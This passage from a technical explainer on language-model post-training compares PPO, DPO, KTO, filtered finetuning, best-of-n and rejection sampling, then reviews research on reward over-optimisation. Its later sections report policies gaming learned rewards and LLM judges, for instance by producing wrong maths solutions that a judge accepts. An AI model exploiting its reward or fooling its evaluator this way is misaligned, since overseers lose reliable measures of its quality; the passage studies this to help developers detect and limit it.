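| PPO | 4 | Fresh answers | Very high | Low |
| DPO on fresh samples | 3 | Fresh answers | Medium | Medium to high |
| DPO | 2 | Fixed pairs | Low | High |
| KTO | 2 | Single answers marked good or bad | Low | High |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends DPO for developers who have varied, high-quality comparisons and want a simple starting point. It recommends PPO if the comparisons cover too few kinds of answer or the model needs to find better ones, provided the developers can afford four to eight times the training cost. KTO suits a company whose users rate single answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

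Developers who can generate and score new answers can still use DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that DPO on newly generated answers slightly outperformed GRPO. On AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, DPO's win rate was 56.6 percent higher with new answers than with fixed data. On chat tasks, the results were about as good when the copy of the model that wrote the answers was updated only every five or ten training steps. Updating it every 100 steps made training unstable.

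## When is supervised finetuning on filtered annotations enough?

DPO needs no separate reward model but still needs pairs of answers, while filtered supervised finetuning needs only good answers. A model writes a batch of answers, people rate them, the developers discard those below some standard, and supervised finetuning trains the model to reproduce the rest. This requires no value model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's customers used a model trained this way in 2022, and many thought it had been trained with RLHF.

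### FeedME

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI sold, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were not trained with PPO. Readers assumed they were because the InstructGPT paper described a recipe that ended with PPO. Few people noticed that OpenAI had mentioned, in a side note to its announcement, that these models learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method.

Later that year, OpenAI named the method FeedME in its model index for researchers. FeedME was supervised finetuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article from the data-labelling company Scale, contrasts FeedME with the training of the next model, text-davinci-003, for which OpenAI used PPO against a reward model.

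By then the mistake had spread into research. One much-discussed essay had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's habit of giving nearly the same answer every time. The model did behave this way, but the essay's explanation didn't hold up once the mistake was corrected. Filtered finetuning may have narrowed the model's answers by itself, or the model may have copied narrow answers from the models that generated its training samples. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, but he didn't specify how OpenAI had trained them.

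Some researchers replied that FeedME should count as reinforcement learning, because repeatedly sampling outputs, rating them and training on the best ones pushes the model towards higher ratings. Others objected that if training treats all good-enough outputs alike, the model never learns to do better than a typical one of them. The mathematics shows when each side is right.

### Why copying accepted answers raises the reward

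*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies an older result from robotics to language models. Suppose people accept or reject each answer y, giving it a reward R(y) of 1 or 0. Let q(y) be the answer's probability under the reference policy that generated the data, and p(y) its probability under the policy being trained.

1. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward J, the sum over all y of p(y) × R(y). Here J is the share of the policy's answers that people would accept.
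2. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) turns this into the sum of q(y) × (p(y) / q(y)) × R(y), which is an average over answers from the reference policy.
3. Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p(y) / q(y) shows that J is at least the sum of q(y) × R(y) × (1 + ln p(y) − ln q(y)).
4. Rejected answers have R(y) = 0 and drop out. Of what remains, only ln p(y) changes during training.

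Supervised finetuning maximises the average of ln p(y) over the accepted answers. Filtered finetuning therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, as long as the reference policy can produce every answer the new policy can.

The earlier example had three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If people reject A and accept B and C, the acceptance rate starts at 0.5. The bound also starts at 0.5, because p and q are still the same. Finetuning on the accepted answers raises the probability of B to 0.6 and C to 0.4. The acceptance rate is then 1, but the bound is only 0.5 × (1 + ln 2) ≈ 0.85. The bound gets looser as the policy moves further from the model that generated the data, which makes it a less reliable guide to which policy is best.

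### Two levers

Qin and Springenberg show the effect with an agent that can pull one of two levers. The left one succeeds half the time and the right one always does. The reference policy pulls each equally often. Among the successful pulls, right outnumbers left two to one, so finetuning on them produces a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds in 5 out of 6 attempts. That improves on the reference policy's 3 out of 4, but the best policy would always pull the right lever and never fail. Filtering keeps the successful left pulls and removes the failed ones, so the finetuned policy still learns to pull the left lever even though it fails half the time.

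Collecting new data from the improved policy and filtering again brings the failures back into play:

| Rounds of filtering | Pulls on the right lever | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 89% | 94% |

Each round doubles the odds in favour of the right lever, because left pulls survive the filter half as often.

Reweighting can achieve the same thing without new data. Qin and Springenberg weight each accepted example by its probability under a recent copy of the policy, divided by its probability under the reference policy. After one round, a right pull has a weight of 0.67 / 0.5 = 1.33 and a left pull has 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.67. Right pulls were already twice as common in the data, so together they now count for four times as much as left pulls, just as they would in a fresh second round.

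The weights can become very large for long answers. If a policy makes each of 500 tokens 1 percent more likely, the answer's weight rises to about 145, and a few such answers can outweigh the rest of the dataset. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which loosens the bound.

They tried this on 1,000 worked solutions that other researchers had selected for quality and variety from 59,000 candidates written by Google's Gemini. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them in the ordinary way solved 56.7 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and correctly answered 60.6 percent of a set of hard science questions. With reweighting, the scores were 66.7 and 64.1 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain there is three problems. The researchers had no access to Gemini's probabilities and used those of their own starting model instead,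 so the theory describes the experiment only roughly.

### A pass mark can't separate good from best

New rounds helped with the levers because the worse lever failed more often. They don't help when two answers both pass every time. Suppose A, B and C deserve scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the developers accept any score of 1 or more. Finetuning gives them probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. B is more likely than C, the best answer, because the reference policy produced B more often. Every answer passes in the next round, so the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 in all later rounds. Reweighting doesn't change them either, since both answers have the same weight.

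Less predictable raters would give better results here. If they passed B half the time and C nine times in ten, each round would shift the policy towards C. The same effect lets a reward model learn the size of a preference from people's inconsistent choices. It also settles much of the argument over FeedME, because repeated filtering approaches the best behaviour if better outputs are more likely to pass, and stalls at "good enough" if they aren't.

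Developers who have graded scores can use them in several ways:

| What the model learns to reproduce | A | B | C | Average score | KL | Best average possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything scoring 1 or more | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.64 |
| The same answers, weighted by score | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| The best of every four samples | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 1.55 |
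| Only answers scoring 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 2.00 |

The last column comes from the exact solution under a KL penalty. Compared with that solution, the plain pass mark moves the model a long way for a modest gain. Keeping only the top score, as FeedME did, gives the highest average but discards 80 percent of the samples and leaves the model with a single answer.

### Best-of-n sampling

The third row of the table is an example of best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Best-of-n sampling requires no training, so developers can also use it directly when replying to users.

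If no two answers have the same score, the chance that a particular answer wins is the chance that all n samples score at most as high as that answer, minus the chance that all of them score lower. With n = 4, C wins with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, B with 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.35, and A with 0.5⁴ = 0.06.

Many papers give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. For n = 4, the formula gives 0.64, but the true value in the three-answer example is 0.56. For long texts, where the model hardly ever writes the same answer twice, the formula is nearly exact.

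Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80 percent for n = 4 and 94 percent for n = 16. They cite several earlier studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. This may be because best-of-n gets close to the highest score possible at its distance from the reference policy. In the table, the best of four comes within 0.02 of that score.

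But best-of-n can't move far from the original model. Even with n = 1,000, the divergence is below 6, and a divergence of 20 would take over a billion samples per prompt. Each reply also takes about n times as much compute. Training the model on the selected answers removes the need to generate n answers for every reply, and repeating the process lets the model move further.

### Training on the winners

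Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, turned this into a loop:

1. The current model writes K answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. A reward model scores them and keeps the best answer to each prompt.
3. Supervised finetuning trains the model on the 2,048 winners, and the improved model starts the next round.

They tested it on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using 112,000 of the human comparisons Anthropic had collected. Before the loop began, they finetuned LLaMA on the answers labellers had preferred in those comparisons, which is itself finetuning on data filtered by people.

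| | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −0.44 | 4.78 |
| After finetuning on the preferred answers | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| Then PPO | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| Then RAFT with K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 |
| The preferred answers themselves | 1.87 | – |

The reward model scored the outputs of the model finetuned on the preferred answers far below those answers, and the outputs of PPO and RAFT above them. These scores are biased towards PPO and RAFT, because both methods trained on them. In a blind test on 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, and the rest were ties. When PPO used a weaker KL penalty, people preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and PPO's 32 times.

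RAFT also finished sooner, in 5 to 7 hours compared with at least 8.7 for PPO. The comparison wasn't quite fair to PPO, because its four models were too much for the available hardware, so the researchers trained only a small set of added weights with PPO but the whole model with RAFT. Increasing K brought diminishing returns, with rewards of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 for K = 8, 16 and 32 in a separate test.

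Meta's researchers used the same approach on a much larger scale for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). They called it rejection sampling and described it as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Up to the fourth version of the model, they used only rejection sampling after the first round of finetuning, and then they added PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and the smaller models were trained on its best answers. PPO can't share data this way because it trains each model on that model's own answers.

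Rejection sampling stayed in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes generating 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and adding the one the reward model scored highest to the finetuning data.

### How many judgements it takes

RAFT and Llama 2 simplify the last step of RLHF, but they still need a reward model. Meta's researchers collected over 1.4 million comparisons to train Llama 2's reward model, but only 27,540 demonstrations for supervised finetuning. They stopped collecting demonstrations and focused on comparisons because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote.

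Filtering by hand avoids the need to train a reward model but requires many human judgements. If one answer in ten earned top marks, collecting 10,000 training examples would take 100,000 ratings, and the next round would take another 100,000. A reward model trained on the same 100,000 judgements can score millions of answers. It needs new judgements as the policy changes, so Meta collected new comparisons every week.

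Sometimes a small set of examples is enough, and a reward model is unnecessary. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes finetuning GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers, written to show how it should handle topics such as violence, health and politics. The researchers revised the set after evaluating the results. Human raters found that the finetuned models' answers matched the intended position better than those of the original models or a control group trained on text of similar length and style, and the effect grew with model size. A large model had presumably learned most of what it needed from its original training, so the examples only had to show which kind of answer was wanted. However, the test covered 40 prompts on the same kinds of topic, and OpenAI left open how well the method would work on the range of prompts that real users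 write.

### What the discarded answers were good for

Throwing away bad answers makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains this in terms of the objective. The log probability of a good answer can rise no higher than 0, where the model gives that answer every time. The log probability of a bad answer can fall without limit, and each drop improves the objective. An algorithm that learns from old bad answers can therefore wreck a model by continuing to make them less likely. PPO needs clipping to prevent this, but filtered finetuning doesn't, because it never trains on bad answers.

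But bad attempts often contain good parts. Suppose the table-cleaning robot has made three recordings:

- From the door, it goes straight to the table and wipes half of it (a medium score).
- From the door, it goes to the cupboard and then wanders off (a low score).
- From the cupboard, it takes a cloth and cleans the whole table (a high score).

Filtering discards the second recording, so a robot that starts at the door learns to go straight to the table. An algorithm that estimates the value of each situation would learn that the cupboard is a good place to be and that the bad recording shows how to get there. Not every reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, since the simplest policy-gradient methods also just reinforce whole runs. This ability probably matters less for language models, because two long answers rarely pass through exactly the same text.

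Qin and Springenberg's experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this. They kept the best 10 percent of a set of recordings, finetuned on those, and compared the results with four reinforcement learning algorithms that learned only from recordings. The rewards came from the simulator, not from people.

| Source of the recordings | Filtered finetuning | With quality scores and reweighting | Best reinforcement learning result |
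|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policies (three tasks) | 104.2 | 104.2 | 102.4 |
| A policy still in training (three tasks) | 57.6 | 67.2 | 74.1 |
| Maze | 59.7 | 63.1 | 87.6 |

The last column uses the best of the four algorithms on each task, which slightly overstates how well reinforcement learning does. Even so, filtering does just as well on expert recordings. When the recordings were of mixed quality, the discarded ones contained useful information, and in the maze they seem to have contained a lot of it.

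### Variety and forgetting

In theory, one round of filtering keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions, but further rounds can narrow the range of answers, as with the levers. In the RAFT experiments, the final model used a slightly more varied vocabulary than either the PPO model or the model both started from. This variety doesn't rule out the problem people noticed in text-davinci-002, because a model can have a rich vocabulary and still give the same answer to a question every time.

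Older evidence on human preferences points to a trade-off between generalisation and variety. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared supervised finetuning with PPO on summarising and following instructions. PPO did better on prompts unlike those in training, but its answers varied much less. The supervised models were trained on demonstrations, not on their own best answers, so the study doesn't show where repeated filtering would fall between the two methods.

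Filtering can also make a model lose abilities. The third version of Llama 2 was trained only on selected samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. If few of the samples selected in one round rhyme, the next model rhymes less often, and its own samples contain even fewer rhymes. To fix this, Meta's researchers added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures.

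### When a program can check the answers

Most of the controlled studies from 2025 use mathematics, puzzles and multiple-choice questions. Answers to these are either right or wrong, which makes the filter nearly perfect, so the results don't transfer directly to human ratings. But they do show that ordinary supervised finetuning has a weakness separate from the choice of examples.

The weakness of supervised finetuning is that it makes very large updates on examples to which the model assigns very low probability, because the gradient of ln π(y) equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). In reinforcement learning, as with COACH, the same division only compensates for how rarely the model samples unlikely answers, but a fixed dataset includes them on every pass. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two gradients and proposes dynamic finetuning, which multiplies each example's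 loss by the model's current probability for it.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that this gives a tighter bound on the reinforcement learning objective than plain finetuning does. They also found a side effect. Examples that the model already finds likely get more weight, which makes them likelier still, and the model drifts away from its starting point while learning from fewer and fewer of the examples. Their remedy is the familiar one, a KL penalty. These are average test scores, in percent, after training on 10,000 examples:

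| | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Plain finetuning | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| Plain finetuning with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| Dynamic finetuning | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| Dynamic finetuning with a KL penalty | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The two columns come from different 7-billion-parameter models. Dynamic finetuning alone helped greatly in mathematics but hurt in medicine, while the combination worked in both. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the combination used 3 percent as much compute as full reinforcement learning on the medical task. When a study finds that reinforcement learning beats plain finetuning, the gap may therefore reflect a poor choice of weights as well as a real limit of supervised training.

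Researchers still disagree about how well supervised finetuning generalises. Zhu and colleagues repeat the common view that supervised finetuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which compares supervised finetuning with GRPO, rejects this view. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) instead supports the view that PPO repairs damage done by supervised finetuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) takes an intermediate position.

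Part of the dispute is over what "out of distribution" means. It can mean a new variant of the trained task, such as a puzzle with changed rules. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, it means general abilities from the original training that the finetuning didn't target. A model could handle the changed puzzle and still have forgotten how to translate French, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

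### Choosing between filtering and reinforcement learning

Whether filtering is enough depends mostly on how often the starting model succeeds. If one answer in ten is good, 30 samples will include at least one good answer 96 percent of the time, so filtering leaves plenty of good answers to train on. That chance falls to 3 percent if only one answer in a thousand is good. A few written demonstrations may then help more than any amount of filtering, because they show the model answers it hardly ever produces by itself.

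Filtering by hand works well when the goal sets a clear standard and any answer that meets it will do, as with a house style, an output format or a policy on sensitive topics. It also suits small teams, who can read every example they train on. If the differences between good answers matter, comparisons are a better use of labellers' time, because filtering doesn't record which of the accepted answers are better.

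Once a reward model has been trained, finetuning on the answers it scores highest is a sensible next step before PPO. This is stable, lets small models learn from large ones, and produces a set of answers that people can inspect for signs that the reward model is giving high scores to bad answers. PPO becomes worth the extra effort when further rounds of filtering stop helping, or when the model has to learn from its failures as well as its successes. By then the policy is moving far from the text that people judged, and over-optimisation becomes a serious risk.

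## What goes wrong when a learned reward is optimised hard?

A reward model scores some answers too low and others too high when they are unlike the ones people judged. Training makes the underrated answers rarer and the overrated ones more common, so the remaining errors are mostly overestimates. Past some point, answers get worse by the true standard as their scores rise, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in model-written summaries when they weakened the KL penalty.

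### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a model writes answers whose true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8, because about half of its score is random error. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, so the score still overstates quality, but more selection still finds better answers.

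The outcome is worse if the errors are concentrated in a rare kind of answer. Suppose the reward model gives 99 percent of answers exactly the right score. The other 1 percent are strange answers of a kind nobody judged. Their true quality is −2, but the reward model gives them all a 5.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
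| 10 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 2.81 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

This reward model would rank about 98 percent of random pairs correctly. Making the strange answers ten times rarer would cut its average error to a tenth, but would only delay the fall until people drew about ten times as many answers. A small error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a bad answer can be so rare in the data that even a huge error on it hardly changes the average, and a policy that always gives that answer still gets a high score.

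*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related 2023 proof for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The proof shows that a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail even though that reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate. A policy trained on deliberately pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

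### A large model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

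The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold score to 0. As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

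- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

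The effect also appears in single answers. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge". Of 100, it was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for individual prompts are noisy, however, and the top-scoring answer of 30,000, about a pothole, had the highest gold score of all.

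### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

- For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

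For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The score returns to 0 at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples, so best-of-n rarely gets that far. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 at a divergence of 20 and returns to 0 at 148. Ordinary training can easily reach divergences that large.

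Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to random error, which reduces the gain without reversing it, as in the first example above. They think β mostly reflects answers unlike those in the training data, as in the example with the strange answers.

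### Model size and data

β fell steadily as the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count increased. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, and small changes in β can greatly affect the peak. In the illustration, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and move it from a divergence of 20 to 106.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many did. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

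Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of these two limits applies, so the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since allowing more adds risk without raising the limit.

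Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million would raise the data limit by only 21 percent, even if every comparison were relevant to the prompt. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gain.

### A new agent on a finished reward model

A reward model can also fail when used to train a new agent from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues found in some Atari games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes in simpler settings, where a program made the comparisons using a known reward.

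McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, practised between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model ran worse. After long practice, most of the compared clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model then had too few examples of the stages between stumbling and running to guide a new agent.

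Such failures matter to anyone who plans to reuse the reward model with a different policy or a stronger algorithm, but not to a developer who only wants the original agent.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the peak. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so developers have to save copies of the policy during training and have people, or a better judge, compare the copies' answers.

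In Gao and colleagues' tests, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation when they trained policies on a single reward model, but this penalty also prevented much of the possible improvement.

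There is also a theoretical objection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty may not help at all if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A new policy could give such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise copy the reference policy. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. But 99,999 answers in 100,000 would be the same as before, so users would see practically no improvement. This doesn't work with normally distributed errors, because extreme scores are so rare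 that making them more common requires a large KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They searched for high-scoring text, and giving the highest-scoring example 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only 0.03. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward.

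Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that optimisation improves true quality. The proof also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. In the example with the strange answers, no error is larger than 7, but all the errors fall on bad answers, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is still terrible.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

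A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar answers alike, including good ones. An ensemble of reward models can be more selective, because models trained separately often disagree about answers unlike those in their data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the models score two answers as follows:

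| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | **1.6** | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Answer B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The mean favours A because of a single high score, which may be a mistake. The two pessimistic rules favour B.

In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the researchers flipped a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. The pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, whereas the mean did. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. This penalty did not noticeably reduce performance.

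Averaging can still help when a finished reward model is used to train new agents. McKinney and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small grid world for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so a single reward model sometimes gave squares there very high scores by accident. Some new agents went to those squares and earned almost no real reward. When trained on the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

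An ensemble of reward models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, mostly on human comparisons. Their accuracy on held-out data differed by less than about a percentage point. But on summaries and assistant replies, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles of models that shared their pretraining, though pretraining five models takes a lot of compute.

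Even the reward models in these ensembles shared some biases. Policies trained for general quality came to write summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual accuracy came to write ones that were too short. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Adding more reward models averages out their independent errors, but the policy converges on whatever the average model rewards, including any bias they all share.

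### Fresh labels on current behaviour

Of these remedies, only judging the policy's latest answers adds information about the reward model errors that the policy has started to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the gold score by βd ln k. The score at the single-round peak is βd, so using four rounds to cover that distance would make it 2.4 times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

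In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, using a gold model to supply about 1,000 comparisons in each. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, although some over-optimisation remained. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

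Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But training only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so new comparisons helped even without extra data. Restarting each round from the original finetuned policy was also safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had over-optimised.

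These policies had only 410 million parameters, and the gold model's judgements were perfectly consistent. Human labellers disagree with each other, and fresh labels would repeat their biases.

### Over-optimisation in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 figures come from models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work still finds that quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues. This also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished answers.

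Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics, with a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. When a 3-billion-parameter judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

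Better judges were fooled less, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when it was trained with them. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with correct answers.

Judges that reason before giving a score do better on fixed tests, but studies disagree about whether they train better policies. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all ended up badly over-optimised. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell, and a KL penalty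 didn't prevent the decline.

With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, but the policies had learned to produce outputs that the gold judge overrated too. Comparing a smaller judge with a gold model exposes the smaller judge's errors only where the two disagree.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite on creative writing. Its reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the gold model gave lower ratings to the policies they trained. Training one reasoning judge for longer raised its accuracy from 79 to 82 percent but made it worse at training a policy. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

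Differences in the judges' training may explain much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues' successful judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, their reasoning judges also produced over-optimised policies, even though the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge fell by less than one point.

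The creative-writing result also depends on a gold model that answers without reasoning, which may favour judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two types of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge only 42 times. It is still unclear which type of judge leads to stories people would prefer, but a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

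## What does a learned reward inherit from the people who judge?

A reward model that predicted people's judgements perfectly would have no errors of its own to exploit, but it would still pass on the faults in those judgements. People make mistakes, judge partly from habit, and often see only part of what an agent did. They disagree about what is good, and a single score has to combine their views.

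### How often people agree

Two labellers who compare the same pair of answers typically agree about three times in four. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 73 percent agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77 percent in a separate group. Expertise doesn't seem to raise agreement much, since the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

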